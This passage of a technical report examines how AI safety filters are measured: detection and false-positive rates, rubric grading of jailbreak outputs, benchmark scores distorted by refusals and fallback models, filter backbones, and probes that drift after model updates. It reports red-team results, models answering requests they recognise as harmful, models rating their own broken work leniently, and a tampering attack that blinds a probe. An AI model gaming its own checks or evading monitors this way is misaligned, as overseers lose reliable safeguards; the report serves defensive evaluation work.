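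The sample of 40 can't be used to correct the 40 answers that got through the combined system either. Those answers had passed at least one check, so a smaller share of them may have been harmful. For example, the system answered a question about ways of executing a person, but Jev gave the response a harm score of only 0.25. The response may have been a factual account of capital punishment, or Jev may have missed something dangerous.

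### Models that recognize harm and still answer

A base model can classify a request as harmful and still answer it. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) asked models to classify prompts as harmful or benign, and separately gave them the same prompts to answer. They report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts it had classified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than 50%.

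The percentages are less clear than this description suggests. The chart behind them counts both prompts that a model called harmful but answered and prompts that it called benign but refused. According to the post *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, the prompts covered every level of harm, with and without tricks for getting around safeguards. Suppose a model called 60 of 100 prompts harmful but answered 10 of them, and called the other 40 benign but refused 20 of them. Its score would be 30%, although it answered only 17% of the prompts it called harmful. The models also date from early 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

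The basic finding is still useful because a model that answers a harmful request may still be able to identify it as harmful. Calling the same model again, only to classify the request as harmful or not, could catch some of the harmful requests it answered the first time.

How much a separate check catches probably depends on why the model failed to refuse. Karne cites earlier work in which tricks wrapped around a request suppressed the refusal but often left the model's internal signs of harm intact. A separate check has a good chance of catching those requests. When requests were worded indirectly, the signs of harm weakened along with the refusals, so the check is more likely to miss the requests that the model answers.

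## How the base model's accuracy changes the result

A base model that rarely refuses may still be of little help to dangerous people if most of the answers they get are wrong. The detection rate doesn't reflect this, because every harmful response that gets past the filter counts as one miss, whether or not its instructions would work. Accuracy also affects how much users lose from false positives, since blocking a harmless question withholds a correct answer only if the model would have given one.

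### Harmful answers that are wrong

Suppose two base models each write 1,000 responses with dangerous technical instructions. The same filter misses 5% of each model's responses, so users see 50 from each. If the first model's instructions are correct 90% of the time and the second's 20%, users get 45 sets of working instructions from the first model and 10 from the second.

The number of working instructions shown to users is H·(1 − d)·a, where H is the number of harmful responses, d is the detection rate and a is the share of instructions that are correct. The filter would have to miss 22.5% of the weaker model's harmful responses to let through as many working instructions as it does when it misses 5% of the stronger model's. A developer who switched from the weaker model to the stronger one might see no change in the detection rate or in harmful exposure, even though users were getting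 4.5 times as many working instructions.

The formula assumes that the filter misses correct and incorrect instructions equally often, which may not be true. Suppose 500 of 1,000 harmful responses are correct, and the filter misses 2% of the correct ones and 8% of the incorrect ones, perhaps because correct instructions contain more specific details. The overall miss rate is still 5%, but only 10 sets of working instructions get through instead of the 25 the formula predicts. If the two miss rates were reversed, 40 would get through. To measure the two rates, a tester has to label correctness separately from harm.

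For some kinds of harm, it makes sense to count harmful texts whether or not they are correct. A threat can frighten its target even if it gets the street name wrong, and a hateful claim about an ethnic group is still hateful if it is false. The same count can mislead for technical instructions, because instructions with errors may not work. They aren't always safe, though, since someone who follows bad advice about chemicals can get hurt, and an expert may be able to correct the mistakes. A tester could therefore report both how many harmful responses got through and how many of those were correct.

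Accuracy matters most when the user can't check the answer. Sharma and colleagues argue that non-experts would get serious help with a weapon only if the model gave them accurate, detailed answers to nearly all of their questions. If a process has ten steps that each need a correct answer, and the answers are independent, a model that is right 90% of the time gets all ten right about 35% of the time, while one that is right 20% of the time does so about once in ten million attempts. The real gap between the models would be smaller, because people can notice a failed step and ask again.

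Disguising a request can itself make the base model less accurate, but the loss can be much smaller for a stronger model. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while the stronger Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest thinking effort.

### Grading against an unguarded model

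Testers can't easily check whether dangerous instructions would work, since that would take specialists or experiments that nobody should run. Sharma and colleagues instead compare each response with the answer to the same question from a helpful-only model, which doesn't refuse. They use a rubric, a list of details expected in a full answer.

To illustrate the method with a harmless question, suppose someone asks how to make yoghurt. The helpful-only model answers five times. For each answer, a language model lists the important details and groups them by topic, such as the temperature of the milk, the starter culture and the hours of incubation. It leaves out words from the question, common knowledge and phrases that might appear in a refusal. The five lists are then merged into one rubric of details that the answers share. A grader gives the response under test one point for each topic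 on which it contains at least one of the expected details.

In the main test, a response counted as a success for the attacker if it scored at least half as much as the average helpful-only answer. If the rubric has 12 topics and helpful-only answers cover 8 on average, a response needs to cover 4, which is a third of the rubric rather than half. For a later automated test, Sharma and colleagues lowered the requirement to a quarter of the average score, with a minimum of two topics, but also required a language model to confirm that the response answered the question. In the example above, a response that covered three topics would fail the main test but could pass the later one.

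The conclusion depends on the pass mark. Sharma and colleagues paid outsiders to try to get answers to ten harmful questions from a model guarded by input and output filters. When a response needed at least half of the helpful-only model's score to pass, nine of the 113 submitted reports contained answers to more than six questions, though none contained answers to all ten. When a response had to match the helpful-only model's full level of detail, no report contained answers to more than five.

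Cunningham and colleagues also used the half-score rule. In about 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious weakness, an attack that got passing answers to more than five of eight questions. An attack that got five would not have counted, so a system with no serious weaknesses by this definition may still have let through a good deal of harmful information.

A rubric score measures how closely a response resembles the helpful-only model's answers, not whether it is correct. If that model gives the wrong temperature every time, the wrong temperature goes into the rubric, and a response that gives the right one gets no point for it. Merging five answers removes occasional mistakes but not consistent ones. If the base model is right only 20% of the time, a response could get full marks and still be useless. Half of a strong model's score probably also represents more real help than half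 of a weak model's, so equal success rates on two models don't mean equal danger.

Length can inflate the score too. Some attackers got high scores with very long responses that touched on many topics, and Sharma and colleagues believe many of these were much less useful than the helpful-only answers.

The rubric does make it possible to separate attempts that the filters stopped from attempts that would have failed anyway. Sharma and colleagues took a random 10% of the attackers' prompts and measured how often different systems gave a passing response:

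| System | Prompts that got a passing response |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model, no filters | About 16% |
| Model trained to refuse, no filters | About 14% |
| With an input filter | 2% |
| With input and output filters | 0.5% |

Even the unprotected helpful-only model gave a passing response only 16% of the time. Sharma and colleagues think this is because attackers had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the filters. With the full system, 99.5% of the attempts failed, but 84% would have failed with no protection. The output filter reduced the success rate from 2% to 0.5%, stopping about three-quarters of the attempts that would have succeeded with the input filter alone.

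### Three ways to count correct answers

False positives also cost more when the base model is accurate. If a filter blocks 100 harmless chemistry questions, users lose 90 correct answers from a model that is right 90% of the time and 20 from one that is right 20% of the time. Testers measure this cost with ordinary benchmarks, but they have to decide how to score the questions that the filter blocked. There are three common choices:

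- Accuracy over all questions is the number of correct answers from the base model divided by all questions, so a block counts as a failure.
- Accuracy over answered questions is the same number divided by only the questions that the base model answered.
- Accuracy with fallback adds the correct answers from the weaker model that takes over after a block, then divides by all questions.

Suppose a test has 500 easy questions and 500 hard ones. The base model gets 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right, while the fallback model gets 90% and 40%. The filter blocks 20 easy questions and 200 hard ones. If the blocked questions are typical of their groups, the results are:

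| Measure | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model without a filter | 775 of 1,000 | 77.5% |
| Over all questions | 636 of 1,000 | 63.6% |
| Over answered questions | 636 of 780 | 81.5% |
| With fallback | 734 of 1,000 | 73.4% |

Accuracy over answered questions is higher than the base model's accuracy without a filter because the filter blocked mostly hard questions. The remaining questions are easier on average, but the filter hasn't improved any answers. If it had blocked 200 easy questions and 20 hard ones, accuracy over answered questions would have been 73.5%, lower than without a filter.

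A tester who sees only the filtered system can still set limits on the base model's accuracy. In this example, it is between 63.6%, if the model would have got all 220 blocked questions wrong, and 85.6%, if it would have got them all right. The range is as wide as the share of questions blocked, so it is of little use when the filter blocks many of them.

### Claude Fable 5 with and without fallback

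In Vals AI's tests, Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond with Opus 4.8 as a fallback and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. This change in scoring moved it from second place to 94th, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*.

Together, the two figures set a lower limit on Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered. Opus 4.8 supplied the correct answers to about 37.6% of the questions, so Fable 5 answered at most 62.4%. Fable 5 got 55.56% of all the questions right, so it was right on at least 89% of those it answered.

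Anthropic reports 94.1% on the same questions for Mythos 5, which is the same model without the extra safeguards. The score with fallback is less than a point lower, which is within Vals AI's margin of error. Without fallback, the blocks lowered the score by nearly 39 percentage points. Fallback worked so well on this test because Opus 4.8 is also good at these questions. If Fable 5 was about 94% accurate on the questions it answered, then the safeguards blocked about 41% of the test and Opus got roughly 92% of the blocked questions right.

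The same change in scoring barely affected the Vals Index, the company's overall score, which fell from 75.14% to 74.92%. Vals AI says the refusals mainly affected four tests: GPQA, MMLU Pro, MMMU and Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which a model carries out tasks by typing commands. The index presumably gives little weight to the kinds of questions that the safeguards block. A buyer who looked only at the index would conclude that the safeguards barely affect performance, which would be roughly true for an office but badly wrong for a chemistry department without fallback.

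These scores apply to the launch settings, under which Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. The August update should have raised the 55.56% score, but the score with fallback probably changed little because it was already close to the unguarded model's.

Fallback lowers accuracy more when the weaker model is much worse at the blocked tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Anthropic reports 88.0% for Mythos 5, 84.3% for Fable 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 fell back to Opus in 20.9% of its attempts. If those had been typical attempts, the fallbacks would have lowered the score by about 1.1 points (20.9% of the 5.3-point gap between Mythos and Opus). The actual drop was 3.7 points, which implies that Fable scored about 18 points lower than Mythos on the attempts that fell back. The safeguards may have triggered mostly on tasks where Mythos has an unusually large lead, or Opus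 may perform worse when it continues work that another model began. Chance could also explain part of the drop, since the benchmark has only 89 tasks.

When the safeguards block a test's central task, a score with fallback provides almost no information about the stronger model. In ProgramBench, a model has to reconstruct a program from its compiled version. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers block this task, so Anthropic gives no separate ProgramBench score for Fable 5.

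The units can also change between reports. In June, Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to another model on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index. In September, it reported that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens for Fable 5.1. These figures don't show whether fallbacks became less frequent, because a task that switches models near the end counts as a whole task in the first figure but adds only a few tokens to the second.

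### The questions that remain

For Fable 5.1, Vals AI published enough detail to calculate all three kinds of accuracy on two tests. In one of them, SRE Bench, 195 of the 262 tasks needed help from a fallback model. Assuming that each task is simply passed or failed, Vals AI's percentages imply these results:

| Test | Over all tasks | Over tasks without fallback | With fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
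| SRE Bench | 10.7% (28 of 262) | 41.8% (28 of 67) | 22.9% (60 of 262) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 79.0% (211 of 267) | 86.5% (211 of 244) | 85.0% (227 of 267) |

On SRE Bench, the highest figure is almost four times the lowest. The 41.8% is Fable 5.1's success rate on the 67 tasks it finished alone. It is not a reliable estimate for the other 195, because the safeguards determined which tasks remained. The 67 may be easier than the rest, or they may need different skills.

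Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of the 100 tasks in one of LatchBio's benchmarks. Across the company's tests, it almost always refused tasks about disease-causing organisms, but it never refused those about model organisms such as zebrafish and mice and seldom refused to write routine data-processing code. LatchBio considers it hard to compare Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 on numbers alone, because Fable attempted fewer problems and they differed in difficulty. A high score on the tasks it answered could show that Fable is good at data processing but reveal little about its knowledge of viruses.

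The software around the model can also change which questions it answers. LatchBio ran one benchmark in two harnesses, programs that give the model its tasks and tools. Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in one and 16.8% in the other. Two testers could therefore give the same model the same questions and get different accuracies on the answered ones, just because the model answered a different set.

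*EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) provides an extreme case. The benchmark hides logic puzzles in invented letters, receipts and logbooks. The model must work out the facts, often without being told the question, and then choose the action that the documents' rules require. Content filters blocked Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts, one attempt failed for technical reasons, and the model answered the other 14. The puzzles are about matters such as who signed for a crate, so the blocks appear to be false positives.

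Eisner scores the facts with F1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fable 5.1 averaged 0.023 over all 600 attempts, the lowest of 25 models, while GPT-6 Sol had the highest average, 0.966. Fable 5.1 is one of the best models if only the 14 attempts it answered are counted. Its scores on those ranged from 0.91 to 1.00, and it got 10 of them completely right, including the final action.

Eisner notes that several of the answered puzzles were among the hardest in the set. But 14 answers would be weak evidence even if they were a random sample. For 10 successes out of 14, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 45% to 88%. Eisner reasonably treats the scores of heavily blocked models as lower bounds, but a lower bound of 0.023 excludes almost none of the possible scores.

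The blocks also depended on how the puzzle was presented. Opus 5's filters blocked all 120 puzzles written in formal notation, but only 56 of the other 480. The puzzles it answered were therefore all in prose, so its accuracy on them isn't directly comparable with that of a model that also answered puzzles in notation. The filters mistakenly blocked about three times as many attempts by Fable 5.1 as by the original Fable 5, which had 206 blocked, although Anthropic had reported fewer mistaken blocks for the newer model in other areas.

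It is fairer to compare models on the same set of remaining questions, as the people who run Agents' Last Exam did for Fable 5. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8, apparently on the same tasks. Over all tasks, Fable with fallback passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%. GPT-5.5's two scores are almost equal, which suggests that the tasks that triggered the safeguards were about as hard as the others. Using shared tasks prevents easier questions from giving Fable an advantage, but it doesn't show how Fable would have done on the blocked ones.

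### Blocks on prompts and blocks on responses

Most of these results are evidence about input filtering. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes classifiers that screen prompts before they reach Fable 5, and Eisner concludes that the filter was blocking the puzzles' text. On LatchBio's biosecurity tests, most refusals came almost immediately, which suggests an input filter, but on its other tests, most refusals came after the model had started work.

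An output filter can also distort accuracy because it acts on the answer itself. Suppose a base model answers 100 equally hard chemistry questions and gets 60 right. If its correct answers contain more specific detail, a filter sensitive to that detail might block 15 of them and only 2 of the 40 wrong ones. Accuracy on the unblocked answers would then fall to 54% (45 of 83). An input filter acts before the model answers, so if it blocked some of these equally hard questions, accuracy on the rest would stay at about 60% on average.

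Developers who test their own output filters can measure this effect directly, because the base model has already written the responses that the filter blocks. The developer in this example could save and grade those responses, and would learn that the filter had removed 15 correct answers. The outside testers of Fable 5 couldn't do the same for questions that the safeguards stopped before the model answered.

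## The model the filter is built from

Most filters contain a language model, called the backbone. It is usually different from the base model, which writes the responses. *AprielGuard* (2025) lists Llama 3.1 8B as the backbone of Llama Guard 3 8B, but Llama Guard 3 8B can filter any chatbot's responses. A filter can score well because its developers trained it well or because its backbone could already recognize harmful text, and the score alone doesn't show which.

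### When the backbone is also the base model

Two kinds of filter use the base model itself. A probe reads the base model's activations, so it has no separate backbone. A developer can also prompt the base model to judge its own output.

Models tend to judge their own recent work too leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write fixes for software bugs and then rate whether the fixes were correct. When the model saw its fix in a new conversation, as text from the user, it rated a working fix above a broken one in about 99% of pairs. This fell to 92% when the model rated the fix one turn after writing it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the fix in the same turn. Most of the drop came from higher ratings for broken fixes.

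The effect was weaker or absent when someone else had written the text, so a test on a fixed collection of other models' responses can overstate how well self-checking will work in use. Most of these experiments covered code and computer actions, but models also rated essays as less harmful when the essays appeared to be their own. A developer has good reason to run the check in a new conversation.

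### Comparing a filter with its own backbone

To find out what filter training added, a tester can prompt the backbone without that training with the filter's policy, then run the backbone and the filter on the same items. The tester should compare them at the same false-positive rate, because either one can catch more harm by flagging more text.

A prompted model usually answers with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", which leaves no threshold to adjust. The tester can instead calculate a score from the probabilities that the model gives to the two words:

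score = P(unsafe) / (P(unsafe) + P(safe))

Suppose two developers each train a filter that catches 94% of harmful responses at a false-positive rate of 2%. Their prompted backbones give these invented results:

| Backbone | Detection by its own verdict | False positives by its own verdict | Detection at 2% false positives | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 12% | 61% | 33 points |
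| B | 97% | 5% | 94% | None |

Training greatly improved backbone A but did not improve B's detection. Judged by its own verdicts, B even looks better than the filter trained from it, but only because it flags more harmless text. The second developer's training could still be worthwhile if the trained filter takes less compute to run, for instance because it doesn't have to process a long policy each time.

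In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained two small models in the same way to check users' prompts against written policies. On their synthetic test set, F1 rose from 74.8 to 80.1 for Gemma4-E4B and from 26.8 to 64.5 for Nemotron-Nano-4B. Gemma made the better filter but gained much less from training. Part of Nemotron's gain may have come from learning the required answer format.

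A very weak backbone makes a poor baseline. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) trained Gemma 3 1B to detect users' attempts to override a financial search tool's instructions. On 581 real user queries, the trained filter was 95% accurate, compared with 80% for the same model simply prompted. But 467 of the queries were safe, so a filter that flagged nothing would also be 80% accurate, and the prompted model's other scores are consistent with it flagging nothing. GPT-5.2, a stronger general model, was only 78% accurate, but its macro F1 (the average of F1 for safe and unsafe queries) was 0.73, compared with 0.45 for prompted Gemma and 0.92 for the trained filter. GPT-5.2 is therefore a more demanding baseline here than prompted Gemma.

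Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, a separate study from Hu and colleagues' Azure test, ran filters and general models on the same items. Most were prompts or other people's statements, and only one of the sets included chatbot responses. The published rates make it possible to compare three filters with their backbones, or close relatives of them, averaged over six test sets:

| Filter and backbone | Detection: backbone | Detection: filter | False positives: backbone | False positives: filter |
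|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, from Mistral 7B | 89% | 89% | 40% | 13% |
| Llama Guard 3, from Llama 3.1 8B | 91% | 66% | 82% | 5% |
| ShieldGemma, from Gemma 2 9B | 92% | 50% | 28% | 4% |

WildGuard caught as much harmful text as its backbone with a third of the false positives, so its training clearly helped, although some of its training data overlapped with one of the test sets. The other two filters caught less harmful text than their backbones and also had lower false positive rates. Raising the backbones' thresholds would have lowered both rates too, so the results for these two filters don't show how much their training added.

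The wording of the prompt also affects the results. Hu's models answered A to flag an item and B to pass it. Swapping the letters cut Llama 3.1 8B's false-positive rate on one set of prompts from 97% to 33% and raised its miss rate only from 0% to 3%. A badly prompted backbone can make training look more useful than it is, so the baseline's prompt is worth some effort too.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard

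OpenAI trained the two gpt-oss-safeguard models from its general gpt-oss models of the same sizes. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the safeguard models with the original gpt-oss models, the larger gpt-5-thinking, and Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI classifier.

In the main test, each model read a text together with several policies. Its answer counted as correct only if it matched the labels for every policy. The table also gives F1 on two public sets, one that OpenAI released in 2022 and ToxicChat:

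| Model | Correct on all policies | F1, 2022 set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

Training raised the strict score by 13.8 points for the larger model and 11.5 for the smaller one, but it raised F1 on the public sets by only 2.5 to 4.2 points. The strict score magnifies small differences because a model must be right on every policy at once. With ten policies and independent errors, for example, a model that was right on 92.6% of individual policies would get all ten right 46.3% of the time, while one that was right on 89.4% would do so 32.5% of the time. The report doesn't give the actual number of policies.

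The report also doesn't give false-positive rates, so some of the gain could come from a different balance between misses and false alarms. The strict test used OpenAI's own policies and labels, which may resemble the training data. ToxicChat consists of users' prompts, and the report doesn't specify whether the texts in the strict test were prompts or responses. OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard.

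Kazemi Rad and colleagues also compared the 20b filter with its backbone, gpt-oss-20b, on prompts. In this test, the reasoning setting affected the score more than the training did. The filter's average F1 was 90.5 with little reasoning and 82.0 with the most, while gpt-oss-20b scored 87.4 on its default setting.

The filter also has trouble with complicated policies. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, asked models to list every rule that a synthetic conversation between a user and a chatbot had broken. The table gives the share of conversations for which the list was exactly right:

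| Kind of policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Ten prompted general models |
|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 38.6% | 39.2–58.1% |
| Rules with exceptions and conditions | 2.0% | 19.3–35.3% |
| The same kinds of rules in unfamiliar terms | 0.2% | 3.5–13.7% |

When the filter judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already picked out, it got 42.3% of the lists right for policies with exceptions and conditions. It seems to handle single rules fairly well but combine them poorly. The test didn't include its backbone, so it's unclear whether training helped or hurt.

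### A newer filter and the effect of the threshold

Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, compared their new filter with prompted general models in November 2026. They tested prompts and responses separately, and their results show why the false-positive rate must be matched. The table gives the results on 4,338 synthetic responses:

| Model | F1 by its own verdict | Harmful caught at 5% false positives | Harmful caught at 10% false positives |
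|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 89.0% | 93.2% | 97.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 81.3% | 48.3% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 80.3% | 31.0% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.6% | 39.5% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 64.7% | 31.0% | 63.7% |

The contrast is sharper on prompts, where DeepSeek's F1 was almost equal to the filter's (88.5% and 88.8%). At a 5% false positive rate, DeepSeek caught 46.6% of harmful prompts and the filter caught 78.6%. At 10%, DeepSeek caught 87.3% and the filter caught 88.6%.

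Models that reason before answering tend to be almost certain of their answers, so most of their scores are close to 0 or 1. If many harmless items have scores near 1, a threshold high enough to pass them also passes many harmful items. Less reasoning can reduce the problem. At 5% false positives, Qwen caught 57.2% of harmful responses on its lower reasoning setting and 39.5% on its higher one. The large gaps at 5% therefore partly reflect how the testers obtained the scores, but those gaps would still matter to an operator who could tolerate only 5% false positives.

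The filter's developers made this test set, and language models wrote and labelled its responses. On public sets of prompts, after items whose labels conflicted with the policy were removed, the filter had an average F1 of 94.1% and the best prompted model had 94.2%. Ovalle and colleagues' results show that the filter is good, but not how much of that is due to its training, because they didn't test their own backbone with a prompt.

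Comparing filters from different developers doesn't isolate the backbone's effect either. *TRACE* (2026) reports that filters built on Qwen models generally detected more harm than similar-sized ones built on Llama, Mistral or Gemma, but those filters also had different training data. In the same study, YuFeng-XGuard-8B had a higher F1 on final responses than Qwen3Guard-8B, although both have Qwen backbones.

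### Probes after a model update

A probe's backbone changes whenever its operator updates the base model. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured what happens if the operator keeps the old probe and threshold. Their probes read users' prompts, not responses.

They trained each probe on the older model's activations and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Then they replaced the model with its update and ran the same test prompts again. They studied 16 updates to open models, two of them with a second set of prompts, which gave 18 cases:

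| Kind of update | Cases | False-positive rate at least doubled | Fell by at least half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly from a model without instruction training to one with it | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Mostly between instruction-trained versions | 9 | 2 | 1 |

The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%, when Mistral 7B was given instruction training. The second group is closer to what a chatbot's operator would do. In both cases in that group where the rate doubled, the standard text around the user's prompt had also changed, so the new model may not have been the only cause.

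Checking how well the probe ranked prompts would not have revealed any of this. In the Mistral case, a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one 91.7% of the time before the update and 91.1% after it. The update raised the scores of both harmful and harmless prompts, so their order barely changed, but many more harmless prompts scored above the threshold.

Shire and Kim's check for this needs no new labels. The operator keeps the harmless prompts that set the threshold, runs them through the updated model, and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their scores. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the share above the threshold T is

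1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Suppose the old scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If the update moves the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2, the estimate rises to about 6.4%. The check raises an alarm if the estimated rate has at least doubled or fallen by at least half.

In 156 combinations of update, prompt set and model layer, the check caught 92% of the cases where the rate had changed that much and raised no alarm in 90% of the others. Counting the stored prompts above the threshold worked about as well (94% and 89%), while checking the ranking caught 2% of the changes.

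If the rate has moved, the operator can use the same stored prompts to set a new threshold. This brought the average false-positive rate back to within 2% of its target in all nine cases of the first group. But a new threshold doesn't necessarily restore detection. In the Mistral case, detection was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% with the new threshold.

The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. When Shire and Kim replaced 10 of 1,000 stored prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the new threshold was so high that the probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. They also showed that an attacker who controlled the update could lower detection for one kind of harm without triggering either check. They detected that attack with a small secret set of labelled harmful prompts, but chose this defence after seeing the attack's results. The study covers open models with up to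 9 billion parameters, so these effects may be larger or smaller in bigger models.

### What to measure again

What an operator needs to re-measure depends on which model changed:

| What changed | Scores for the same text | What to measure again |
|---|---|---|
| The base model, with a separate filter | Stay the same | Share of harmful responses, and both error rates on new responses |
| The filter's backbone | Can change | Threshold, and both error rates on stored responses |
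| The base model, with a probe or self-check | Can change | All of these |

If the probe scores responses, the operator can first run the old responses through the new model to see how the scores have changed, then collect and label new responses to see how the text has changed. Anyone using a prompted commercial model as a filter should run a stored test set regularly, because the provider may update the model without notice.

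An operator can check a filter's false-positive rate with stored harmless text, but needs harmful text to check its detection rate. When Shire and Kim replaced one instruction-trained version of Mistral 7B with the next, the false-positive rate fell by about 95%, but the detection rate also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%. An operator who checked only the false-positive rate would have thought the update had improved the filter.
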